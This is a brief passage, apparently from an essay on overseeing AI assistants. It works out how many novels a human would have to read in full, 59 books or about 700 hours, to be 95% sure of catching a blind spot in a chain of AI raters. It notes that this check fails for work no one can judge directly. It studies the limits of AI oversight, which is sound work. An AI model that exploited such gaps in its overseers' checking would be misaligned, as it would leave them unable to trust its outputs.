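A developer could use some direct ratings to check the chain. If a blind spot affected one novel in 20, someone would have to read 59 randomly chosen novels in full for the developer to be 95% sure of including an affected one. At 12 hours each, that is about 700 hours of reading, and the reader would still have to notice the fault. This check is impossible for work that nobody can judge directly, so the developer would have to test the assistants on easier cases and hope that the same blind spots showed up there.
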